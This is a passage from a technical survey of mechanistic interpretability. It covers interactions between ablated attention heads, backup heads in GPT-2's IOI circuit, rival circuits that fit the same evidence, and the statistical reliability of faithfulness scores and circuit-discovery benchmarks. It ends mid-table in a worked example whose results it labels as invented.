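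In the language model OLMo 1B, ablating one such group of ten heads reduced accuracy on ordinary text from 27.8% to 10.4%, while ablating random groups of ten slightly reduced the prediction error. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token, ablating a group of 22 heads improved predictions. Heads that are active together therefore don't always support the model's predictions. Even the OLMo result doesn't show that the ten heads interact, because Xu did not compare their joint effect with the sum of their separate effects.

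**By similarity of effects.** *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) clusters a graph of estimated influences between components into "supernodes". This method needs little prior knowledge but has the greatest risk of circularity. Suppose no heads interact, and a researcher estimates one head's interaction with each of the other 143, with independent standard errors of 0.036 logits. The 12 largest estimates will sum to about 0.8 logits by chance. If the researcher groups those 12 heads and tests the group on the same prompts, it will seem to interact strongly with the first head, even though the expected interaction on new prompts is zero.

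Components can be grouped into **learned features**, which are directions in activation space that may each involve many neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that recent work builds circuits from sparse features instead of the original components. Finding these features requires training a second model on the activations and choosing how many features to use and how sparse they should be. Features often outnumber neurons, so there are fewer interactions to measure mainly because only a few features are active on any one prompt. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out that even unsupervised methods make assumptions about which units are worth studying. If those assumptions are wrong, the interactions between the units may explain little.

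Shuffling the group labels while keeping the group sizes the same is a useful check on any of these methods. If the real groups don't give better results than the shuffled ones, the labels have added nothing. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which searches for sufficient sets of neurons in networks based on brain wiring, includes this control.

### Coarse-to-fine search

Grouping can also help find individual pairs of heads that interact. The researcher measures the interactions between groups, splits only the groups that interact, and repeats this until each group is a single head. For GPT-2 small, testing all pairs of attention layers takes 79 measurements. If two layers interact through a single pair of heads, repeatedly halving both layers finds that pair in at most 32 more measurements.

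This search never tests pairs within a layer. To include them, the researcher can start with all 144 heads as one group and keep splitting every group in two. Each interaction then contributes to exactly one split, the first one that separates its members:

loss(all heads) = sum of single losses + sum of the excess between the two halves at each split

Covering all 143 splits takes only 288 measurements. These include every interaction of every order, but only as 143 sums, and interactions within the same sum can still cancel.

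Statisticians have long used similar searches in experiments with many inputs. *Sequential Bifurcation* (Bettonvil, 1989) describes a method, resembling binary search, for inputs whose effects add up and have known signs. *Detection of interactions in experiments on large numbers of factors* (Lewis and Dean, 2001) compares two strategies for the first stage. One measures only each group's own effect, while the other also measures interactions between groups.

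Measuring interactions in the first stage is important for finding backups. Shi, Kleijnen and Liu write in *Factor screening for simulation with multiple responses* that sequential bifurcation works best if inputs with no important effects of their own also have no important interactions. The OR network violates this condition. The hierarchical search that *AtP* uses as a baseline has the same weakness, because it opens the blocks with the largest effects first, and neither block has an effect if the two components of an OR are in different blocks.

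Measuring interactions between groups can still miss a pair if other interactions offset it. In the OR(1, 3) + AND(2, 4) network, a researcher who starts with {1, 2} and {3, 4} measures an excess of 0 and so never splits the groups. Exact cancellation is probably rare, but many weak interactions can also hide a stronger one. Suppose one pair of heads in two layers has an excess of 0.1 logits, and the other 143 pairs vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.24, more than twice the 0.1 excess.

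A search can also find an interaction between two groups that disappears when one of them is split. In the three-component OR, {1, 2} interacts with {3}, but after {1, 2} is split, neither 1 nor 2 alone interacts with 3. In that case the researcher should report the interaction at the group level.

Repeating the search with new random groups helps if there are only a few interactions. With 12 groups of 12 heads, a given pair is in the same group 7.7% of the time. If only one other pair interacts, with equal strength and the opposite sign, it cancels the first about 1% of the time. Two independent partitions therefore both hide the pair less than 1% of the time. Many weak interactions are harder to deal with, because every partition includes them.

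### Conditional co-ablation

If researchers already know one important group, they can test every other head against it. Gong and colleagues call their version of this *conditional co-ablation*. For the IOI task, the known group is the three name movers:

1. Ablate each of the other 141 heads alone and record the changes in all the logits.
2. Ablate the three name movers together.
3. With the name movers still ablated, ablate each of the 141 heads again and record the further changes.
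4. Score each head by how much larger its effect is in step 3 than in step 1.

The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability under the intact model. Raising every logit by the same amount has an effect of zero, as it should, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The change in a head's effect between steps 1 and 3 is its excess with the whole group. It combines seven interactions: three pairs, three triples and one set of four. Not counting the intact run, the procedure takes 283 measurements, compared with 567 for measuring each head's pair interactions with the three name movers.

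A randomly chosen backup scored higher than a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. This figure was 67% for the best of four standard importance scores for the intact model, and 76% for the effects from step 3 alone. Using only the pair interactions gave 93%, so higher-order interactions added little to the ranking here. When Gong and colleagues replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads that caused similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%. So the ranking depends on which heads they ablate first, as well as on how much damage that does.

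However, only four of the eight highest-scoring heads were known backups. Some of the others may also compensate. With the name movers ablated, fixing the top eight at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. Ranking heads by how closely their activity followed that of the name movers also achieved 93%, so in this case the backups were not hard to find without ablation.

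The score can also miss a head whose effect changes sign. Ablating the name movers changes the effect of the backup head L11H2 on the logit difference from negative to positive. The excess is +0.60, but the effect shrinks in magnitude, so a score based on the logit difference alone would rank this head low. The full set of logits may still contain other evidence.

Ablating the groups jointly gives a clearer picture of how they interact:

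| Heads ablated | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | +0.63 |

The excess between the name movers and the backups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, while the interactions within the two groups total −0.09. Almost all the compensation is therefore between the groups, so grouping heads by role makes it visible. Gong and colleagues report that the joint loss for a random set of 11 heads was about equal to the sum of the individual losses, so ablating many heads at once does not by itself explain the excess.

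The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. For four types of heads, Gong and colleagues compared the scores with a direct measure of how much each head compensated on new prompts. The average rank correlation was 0.12, but it was positive in 11 of 12 tests. The method also depends on the starting group. Adding four unrelated heads to the name movers reduced the success rate from 94% to 74%, but starting with one name mover worked as well as using all three.

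## Checking whether a circuit is the only one that fits

Studies of interacting components often end by proposing a circuit, such as the name movers together with the backups that replace them. Researchers usually test a circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the model keeps the behaviour. But a second circuit that shares few components with the first might also pass. In that case, faithfulness alone doesn't show that the first circuit is how the model does the task.

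### What makes an explanation identifiable

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats explaining a network as a statistical problem. The researcher chooses a set of experiments, a list of allowed explanations and a measure of how badly each explanation predicts the results. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one explanation on the list has the lowest error.

If two circuits tie, repeating the same experiments on more prompts of the same kind measures both errors more precisely but doesn't break the tie. Credit scores had a similar problem, because even a complete table of outputs didn't determine them.

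Explanations can fail to be unique in three ways:

- *Different components*: circuits in different parts of the model reproduce the same behaviour.
- *Different algorithms*: researchers agree on the components but can interpret what they compute in several ways.
- *Different levels of description*: the behaviour has one circuit made of whole layers and heads, and another made of neurons.

Descriptions of a model at different levels can be compatible and still suggest opposite conclusions about whether a task has its own circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* extracted circuits for individual examples in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Circuits made of whole components were similar across the examples of a task, but also across tasks, because they consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. Circuits made of neurons were specific to a task but varied from one example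 to the next.

### Two paths to the same output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a version of the OR network to illustrate the problem. The input X is 0 or 1, components A and B each copy it, and the output is A OR B. The candidate circuits are A alone, B alone, both, and neither. To test a circuit, the researcher sets the components outside it to 0.

With A alone, the output is A, which equals X, so the circuit is perfectly faithful. The same is true of B alone and of both together. The empty circuit fails only when X is 1.

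Choosing the smallest faithful circuit leaves a tie between the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B. It also rules out the circuit with both, which is arguably the best description of the network. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats them alike can break the tie.

Interventions on single components do settle the matter. A circuit predicts what happens when the researcher sets one of its own components, and it predicts no change when they set a component outside it. The predicted outputs are:

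| Experiment | Network | Circuit A | Circuit B | Circuit A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 0 | X | **0** | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | **X** | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | **0** | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | **X** | 1 | 1 |

Wrong predictions are in bold. Only the circuit with both components predicts every result correctly. The two single ablations would be enough to show this, even though neither changes the output. For example, circuit A predicts that ablating A destroys the behaviour, but the behaviour survives.

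Adding experiments can only shorten the list of explanations that fit perfectly. In this example, the researcher knew which experiments would distinguish the candidate explanations, but in a large model, finding those experiments is the hard part.

### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute the XOR of two bits. They tested two strategies that interpretability researchers use.

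The "where then what" strategy finds a circuit first and interprets it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues tested each possible circuit by removing everything outside it, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to assign a logic gate to every neuron so that each neuron's label followed from the labels of the neurons feeding it. They found 45,543 such interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

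A single neuron can have several interpretations because a logic gate has only two values and an activation can have more. Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of two input bits, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if a researcher counts both 1 and 2 as "on", and AND if only 2 counts. Both interpretations can be consistent if other neurons in the layer provide the information that the next layer needs.

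The "what then where" strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that carry its intermediate values. It uses a stricter test, the *interchange intervention*, in which the researcher replaces those neurons' activations with their activations on another input and checks whether the output changes as it would if the algorithm's intermediate value had been swapped. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to locate them in the network with a perfect score. Both algorithms passed, so in this case the test did not identify a unique explanation.

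As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These numbers overstate the variety somewhat. The full network is itself one of the 85 perfect circuits, and others may differ only in neurons that the task doesn't need. Training on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Large language models perform many tasks, so they may have fewer competing circuits than their size suggests, but nobody can count their circuits to check.

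In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

### Different circuits for the same task in GPT-2

Researchers can't list all the rival circuits in a language model, but they can search for them. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a method that learns which connections between components to keep and sets all others to zero. After finding one circuit for the IOI task in GPT-2, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

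Both circuits chose the right name on every prompt. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, out of about 32,500, and they shared 96. That is 4.1% of the connections that appear in at least one of the two circuits, compared with about 1.9% for two random sets of the same sizes. For eight other standard tasks, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20 circuits for IOI.

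The circuits differ much less in which components they use. One includes 68% of the model's components and the other 73%, and the overlap is 64%, compared with about 54% for random sets of those sizes. So the two circuits mostly connect the same components in different ways, and comparing only the components would show much less disagreement.

The circuits also don't behave like backups. Removing the first circuit from the full model leaves 93% of the second one's connections in place, but accuracy falls to 46%, no better than guessing between the two names. If the second circuit were a backup, it should have taken over. It may have failed to do so because the 96 shared connections are essential, or because the rest of the model interferes once part of it is missing. The search also favoured circuits whose removal breaks the task.

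Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that such circuits are all active during normal operation. Their main test doesn't establish this, because it runs each circuit with the rest of the model silenced.

An extreme example is a circuit of only three connections, found by looking for what many circuits had in common. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer to head L10H7 and then to the output, and it gets 86.7% of the prompts right. Yet L10H7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the correct name in the intact model. In this circuit, no connection feeds the signals that determine where the head attends, so it attends equally to all tokens up to its position. It then probably lowers each name's score in proportion to how often the name occurs, so the name that occurs only once scores highest. This would solve the task, but by a different method from the one Wang and colleagues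 traced.

In the full model, cutting any one of the three connections leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more, but cutting any two reduces it to about 31%. This would be a very strong interaction. It is also strange for three connections in a row, because once the last one is cut, the middle one can affect the output only through the MLP layer that follows the head and the model's final layer. The result would be worth replicating before relying on it.

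Whether the three connections are indispensable also depends on what counts as one task. When the search had to avoid them, it found no good circuit for IOI as a whole, but it found good circuits for each of the two orders in which the names can appear. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes how a single faithful circuit can combine distinct mechanisms that the model uses on different examples. The paper therefore groups examples that the model seems to process similarly and looks for a separate circuit for each group.

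#### The theoretical argument

Chen, Jin and colleagues also argue mathematically that rival circuits should be common. There are so many possible circuits that, on a short enough list of prompts, two of them must produce almost the same outputs. But this argument only works if the effects of the circuit's parts approximately add up, which leaves out strong interactions. The researchers also show only that two circuits match each other, and have to assume that they match the full model.

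The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of prompts grows. The proof counts subsets of heads and MLP layers. GPT-2 small has 156 of these components, which gives about 10^47 subsets. If the score on each prompt can take 100 distinguishable values, 24 prompts allow 10^48 combinations of scores, so no two circuits have to match on every prompt. The rival circuits that the researchers found are better evidence of non-uniqueness than the theorem.

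### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asks how much of a group of neurons is necessary for its effect. The paper starts from a demonstration by the company Goodfire with the model Qwen3-32B. When asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, the model answers "Scar". When 18 selected neurons are removed, it answers "Simba", the main character, but removing 18 random neurons makes little difference.

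Yavuz selected groups of 12 neurons in smaller models and measured all 4,096 subsets of each group, but did not test those 18 neurons. Yavuz intervened only at the last token of the prompt. The main score was the logit difference, which Yavuz calls the margin.

#### A group that passes the usual checks

In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two cities in ten questions about capitals. Zero-ablating the 12 selected neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while ablating 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effects of ablating each neuron separately predicted the effects of ablating subsets of them almost perfectly (R² = 0.99), and no pair interacted by more than the study's threshold. Ablating the group had similar effects on reworded questions and on ten new ones.

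The neurons in the group showed no sign of carrying information about any particular capital, although zero ablation made them look like a simple, additive circuit for naming capitals. When Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. The activations were nearly constant, with a size of about 2.5 and a typical difference from their average of 0.12. Zero ablation had removed a constant signal that the model needs.

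For eight of the ten questions, subsets with no neurons in common each produced at least half of the group's effect. This can happen without any backup mechanism. If 12 neurons contributed equally and independently, any six would produce half of the effect, so 924 subsets of the minimum size would qualify.

#### Questions with two steps

The second experiment used questions like the one about *The Lion King*, where the model has to find an intermediate answer (Simba) before the final one (Scar). Yavuz patched in activations from the question that asks only for the intermediate answer. The answer "flips" if the model then gives the intermediate answer a higher logit than the correct one.

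| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answer flips with all 12 neurons patched | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Neurons in the smallest subset that flips it | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped questions with two disjoint subsets that each flip the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| R² of the additive model | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Interacting pairs | 4 of 726 | 7 of 726 | 11 of 660 |

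Patching 12 random neurons never flipped an answer. The selected neurons were much more specific than those in the first experiment. They had similar effects on rewordings of the same question, but little effect on other questions when Yavuz patched in their matching activations. But part of the effect was disruption, because activations from an unrelated question also lowered the margin by 85% to 92%.

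Flipping the answer rarely requires overwriting the full group. Often, overwriting either of two separate parts of it is enough, as in an AND network, so these parts are not backups for each other.

The disjoint subsets may mostly result from the threshold for a flip. If effects add up and the whole group lowers the margin by more than twice its original value, two disjoint subsets can each lower it below zero. In these models the joint effects were usually somewhat smaller than the sum of the separate ones, which makes such pairs of subsets even more likely. Consistent with this, disjoint subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with an original margin below 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data.

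The small number of interacting pairs is weaker evidence than it seems. The models ran in a 16-bit format, and a pair counted as interacting only if it deviated from additivity by at least three times the measured rounding noise. That threshold was 1.5 logits in the noisiest model. The selection also favoured neurons with large individual effects, so it could have missed pairs that matter only together. All these results concern subsets of 12 chosen neurons, so there may be other groups elsewhere in the model.

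### Redundancy or a weak test

Two circuits may both fit because the model can do the task in two ways, or because the test can't detect the difference between them. If the model is redundant, a good explanation should include both pathways, as in the two-path example. If the test is weak, one or both circuits may be wrong.

To check whether two circuits are redundant, a researcher can treat each as a group and measure their excess joint effect. If they are redundant, the effect should be clearly positive, as it is for the name movers and backups in GPT-2 small. The two circuits that Chen, Jin and colleagues found don't look redundant by this standard, since removing either one alone breaks the task. If the circuits overlap, their shared parts need a separate test, because removing either circuit removes those parts too.

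Mueller distinguishes two forms of redundancy: overdetermination, where both causes act at once, and preemption, where one cause keeps the other from acting. If two people throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it together, the breaking is overdetermined, but if one rock arrives first, it preempts the other. Most backup heads resemble the later rock, so a description of the intact model could reasonably leave them out, but a prediction about ablating the name movers has to include them. In 2024, Mueller noted that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model, where several causes of one effect usually add up.

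A stricter test can show whether the original one was too weak. Chen, Jin and colleagues used the Edge Pruning method to find IOI circuits from different random starting points, then compared them. When the circuits only had to score the right name above the wrong one, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4%. When they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the least similar pair overlapped by 34%. Much of the variety therefore came from testing only two tokens, though large differences remained under the stricter test.

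A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. A circuit may include only one of a head's many outgoing connections, but many studies leave all of them intact during testing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that this can raise accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. In such cases, most of the apparent success comes from connections outside the proposed circuit.

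Another control is to run the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* did this for a simpler method, which trained classifiers to read the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of the language model BERT. Classifiers on every layer did much better than guessing, but no layer's result was significantly better than those from 100 randomised copies. If a circuit search succeeds equally well on random networks, its success is little evidence of what the trained network has learned. Twenty copies are enough for a test at the 5% level, because the p-value is 1/21 if the trained network scores higher than all of them.

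### What to do about several explanations that fit

Researchers can try to rule out rival circuits with *richer interventions*. Setting single components to different values was enough in the two-path example, and replacing activations with those from other questions exposed the problem with the capital-city neurons. Comparing two known circuits this way takes little compute, but ruling out circuits that nobody has proposed is much harder because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. Méloux and colleagues also show that even a strict intervention test can leave many explanations if researchers are free to choose how an algorithm's values correspond to activations.

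Preferring simpler explanations narrows the list without extra experiments, although the smallest circuit is hard to find. But simplicity is a poor guide to redundancy, as the two-path example shows. Méloux and colleagues also question rejecting a completely different explanation just because it has one more component.

#### Equivalence classes

If several explanations still fit, a researcher can report all of them as an *equivalence class*, a set of explanations that the available tests cannot distinguish. For the two-path network without interventions, the researcher would report that either path is sufficient, rather than choose one arbitrarily and present it as a discovery. In a language model, the class is usually too large to list, so researchers have to describe it from a sample.

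For example, Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involves copying a token from earlier in the prompt. The prompts used rare tokens, common tokens or a mixture. Circuits for different token frequencies overlapped slightly less than circuits for the same frequency, which could suggest that the models process rare and common tokens differently.

The researchers then tested each circuit on the other kinds of prompts. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency improved accuracy on the other frequencies 81% to 97% as much as on their own frequency. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most frequencies recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance, so the different circuits seem to be versions of one mechanism. The same analysis did detect a difference in small transformers trained to follow two different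 rules, which shows that it can detect separate mechanisms. The work took about 736 GPU-hours, for models with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) apply a similar idea to algorithms. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, they create variants of each network by changing parts outside its circuit, then check whether the variants' internal activations are as similar to the other network's as to those of the network they came from.

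The method was tested on transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The test covered six known algorithms, with 100 networks for each. Networks that used the same algorithm had high scores with each other. Different sorting-based algorithms averaged 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with counting-based ones. For IOI, the average was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, which fits earlier evidence that the families use different circuits.

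This method can show that two models probably work the same way without anyone having to describe how. But it requires knowing which parts are outside the circuit. If the circuit is wrong or leaves out a backup component, some of the "equivalent" variants may not be equivalent.

#### Different explanations for different purposes

A third response is to accept several explanations and judge each by its use. Physicists do this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. An engineer pruning a model needs a set of components that works without the rest, while someone disabling a behaviour needs to know about every backup component, so they can use different circuits without contradicting each other.

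Each explanation supports only the kind of claim that researchers have tested it for. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that an ablation can show that removing a circuit changes the model's behaviour on the tested prompts, but that calling the circuit a key mediator of the behaviour is a stronger claim. *Position* (2026), which examines the unstated assumptions of interpretability papers, lists two that such a claim needs: the circuit includes all the causal pathways, and patching it doesn't activate another pathway that is normally dormant.

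Rival explanations that fit the original prompts well can also disagree on new ones. The three-connection circuit for IOI probably relies on how often each name occurs. If so, it should fail on a prompt that mentions both names twice, even if the context makes the right answer clear. To predict the model's behaviour on such prompts, a researcher has to find out which explanation is right for them.

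## What to report when interactions cannot be measured in full

Measuring every interaction in a large model, or ruling out every rival circuit, takes far more runs than researchers can afford. Published studies therefore report summaries, each of which supports only a narrow claim about interactions:

| Summary | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked single-component effects | How much each component matters while the others are in one particular state | What happens when several fail together |
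| Circuit faithfulness | Losing everything outside the circuit costs little while the circuit is intact | How the circuit's own components interact, and whether others would replace them |
| Circuit completeness | The circuit and the model respond alike to losing certain components | Combinations that nobody tested |
| Group knockouts | Two chosen groups back each other up or work in series | Groups that nobody thought of |
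| Linear surrogate | Effects roughly add up for random ablations of one size | Ablations of other sizes, and rare combinations |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that a faithfulness score is itself a joint effect. A small loss may therefore mean either that the components outside the circuit do little or that their effects cancel.

Completeness, which Wang and colleagues proposed for the IOI circuit, comes closest to a test for interactions. It removes the same set K of circuit components from the circuit and from the whole model, then compares the two. If "rest" stands for everything outside the circuit, the gap is:

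v(N without K) − v(circuit without K) = loss(rest) + excess(K, rest)

A complete circuit has a small gap for every subset K, but the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have 67 million subsets, so researchers can try only a few. When K is the whole circuit, the gap is the −1.08 logits measured in the earlier knockouts, which is not small.

### Linear surrogates

A linear surrogate gives each component one score and predicts the effect of any ablation by adding the scores up. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, fitted such surrogates with a method called COAR (component attribution via regression):

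1. Ablate a random subset containing a fixed fraction of the components, and record the model's output on one input.
2. Repeat this for many subsets.
3. Fit a linear regression to the results.
4. Predict the outputs for new subsets, and calculate the correlation with the real outputs.

The COAR experiments mainly used image classifiers. For a small classifier with 2,306 components, they used 50,000 subsets, each ablating 10% of the components. The correlation between predicted and measured outputs on new subsets averaged 0.74, so the additive model explains roughly 55% of the variance. With about 22 subsets per component score, the regression should be fairly precise, so most of the remaining variance probably comes from interactions. This reasoning doesn't work for the largest model tested, which had 82,944 components and only 2.4 subsets per score.

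Comparing a method's predictions with those from single ablations is also informative. In a classifier with 22,720 components, COAR's predictions for ablating 5% of them correlated at 0.65 with the real outputs, while predictions from single ablations correlated at 0.34. The measured effect of a single ablation on a given input has no sampling error, so if effects added up, their sum would predict the larger ablations almost perfectly.

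In the earlier example of a ten-head chain, a surrogate fit heavily ablated models but failed for the intact one. A surrogate can also fit lightly ablated models and fail for heavily ablated ones. Suppose 80 components each add 1 to the output, and 20 others are backups for each other, so that the output falls by 20 only when at least ten of them are ablated. If each component has a 10% chance of ablation, ten or more backups are almost never ablated together, and the predictions of a surrogate that ignores all 20 have a correlation above 0.999 with the model's output. At a 50% chance, the same surrogate's correlation is 0.41.

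Shah and colleagues found a gentler decline in correlation, from 0.74 with 10% of components ablated to 0.68 with 15%. That range is narrow compared with a faithfulness test of the IOI circuit, which ablates 82% of GPT-2 small's heads. Correlation also doesn't reflect errors of scale, so a surrogate that predicts every loss to be half its true value can still have a correlation of 1.

Additive scores can still be useful for choosing components. Ablating eight components that COAR selected cut a classifier's accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20%, while its overall accuracy hardly changed. Bair and colleagues' head search (2026) needs far fewer masks than COAR, and ProxySPEX (2025) adds interactions.

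### Why faithfulness scores vary

Miller and colleagues list six choices behind a faithfulness score, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to ablate whole components or the connections between them. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of whole heads, the median recovery rose well above 100%. Replacing mean ablation with resample ablation lowered the scores, and so did ablating at every token position. Scores also depended on the order of the names in the sentence and on how many prompts were used to compute the mean.

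Even the order of averaging affects the faithfulness score. Suppose the model's logit difference is 0.05 on one prompt and 3.5 on another, and the circuit's is 0.55 and 3.0. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives a faithfulness of 100%, while averaging the two prompts' percentages gives 593%. Neither score shows that the circuit is off by 0.5 logits on each prompt.

Small denominators like the 0.05 here probably explain the most extreme scores. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores of tens of thousands of percent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) shows that such scores usually occur on prompts where the full model barely shows the behaviour. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts, so it makes sense to report the gap in logits and its spread across prompts beside the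 percentage.

This doesn't explain why ablation methods give different results, which is partly because they test different things. In one compiled network that Miller and colleagues studied, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection has to be included in the circuit. Resample ablation leaves the information unchanged, because the positions are the same in every input, so the connection can be left out.

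### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A faithfulness percentage has no natural pass mark. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* proposes three strict tests:

- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the model outscore each other about equally often.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score is unrelated to the intact model's score.
- *Minimality*: removing any connection from the circuit matters more than removing one from a random path added to it. This test uses a Bonferroni correction for the number of connections.

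Two compiled circuits passed all three tests. Of four circuits researchers found in trained models, the one for repeating text passed independence and minimality, and the one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The other two, IOI and Greater-Than, failed all three tests but were still more faithful than most random circuits, even those with 90% as many connections as the whole model.

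Failing the minimality test doesn't prove that a connection is useless, since it may have a backup. Removing several connections together is more informative. Removing about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, or half of the Greater-Than circuit's, hardly changed faithfulness. Passing the equivalence or independence test can also be weak evidence, since a test on a small sample may miss a real difference.

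### Circuits from resampled data

The tests above take the circuit as given, but a different sample of prompts might have produced a different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured this variation by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement, a method called *bootstrapping*. The study repeated the circuit search on 100 such samples for three tasks, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

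The average Jaccard index between two circuits, which is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, was 0.56. Changing the search settings could have a larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, some settings gave circuits whose Jaccard index with a typical circuit for the same task was below 0.1.

Some of this variation is real, because even with exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was typically about half its mean. With attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Averaging over 1,000 prompts would still give most connections a fairly precise score, so much of the instability may come from connections close to the cut-off.

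The Jaccard index also exaggerates small differences between small circuits. Two six-connection circuits that differ in one connection score 0.71, below the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. In the instruction-tuned model, the IOI circuits had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about the stability of circuits that reproduce the model's behavior.

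Better estimates can increase the overlap between circuits found from different samples. EAP-IG, a common search method, applies Integrated Gradients to connections by averaging the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and the clean input. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each step's gradient by the activation's change during that step. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts each, the circuits they found overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more.

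Researchers should report results separately for each sentence template, because the circuit they find can depend on the wording. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found two groups of templates, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. A circuit averaged over all the templates may therefore describe none of them well, and more data of the same kind won't remove these differences.

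### What benchmarks score

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares circuit-discovery methods on four tasks by measuring faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. It reports CPR, the average faithfulness across sizes (higher is better), and CMD, the average distance of faithfulness from 100% (lower is better). It uses random circuits as a control. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the same two scores. One successful entry bootstrapped the prompts and dropped connections whose effect changed sign between samples.

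CPR and CMD reward different things. CPR favours circuits that leave out harmful components, and one method averaged a CPR of 320% on IOI in Gemma-2 2B. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding harmful components, because including them lowers faithfulness.

Neither score tests whether a method has found the interactions, since a perfectly faithful circuit can leave out a backup. The results suggest that single effects can be a poor guide. On IOI in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, exact patching of one connection at a time had a CMD of 0.49, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG. Mueller and colleagues say this may be because single effects don't predict the effects of joint ablations, or because they ran exact patching on fewer examples. A more direct benchmark would test how well each method predicts the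 loss from ablating new sets of components.

### A worked report for a 20-head circuit

Suppose a researcher proposes a circuit of 20 heads in GPT-2 small and has 1,000 pairs of clean and corrupted prompts that were not used to choose it. The researcher first reports that the score is the logit difference, the replacement values come from the corrupted prompts, and patching covers all token positions. Noising patches only the heads being tested, so the results describe a nearly intact model rather than one with half of its heads missing.

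In the table, one run means measuring one combination of patched heads on all 1,000 pairs. The results are invented, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

| Measurement | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
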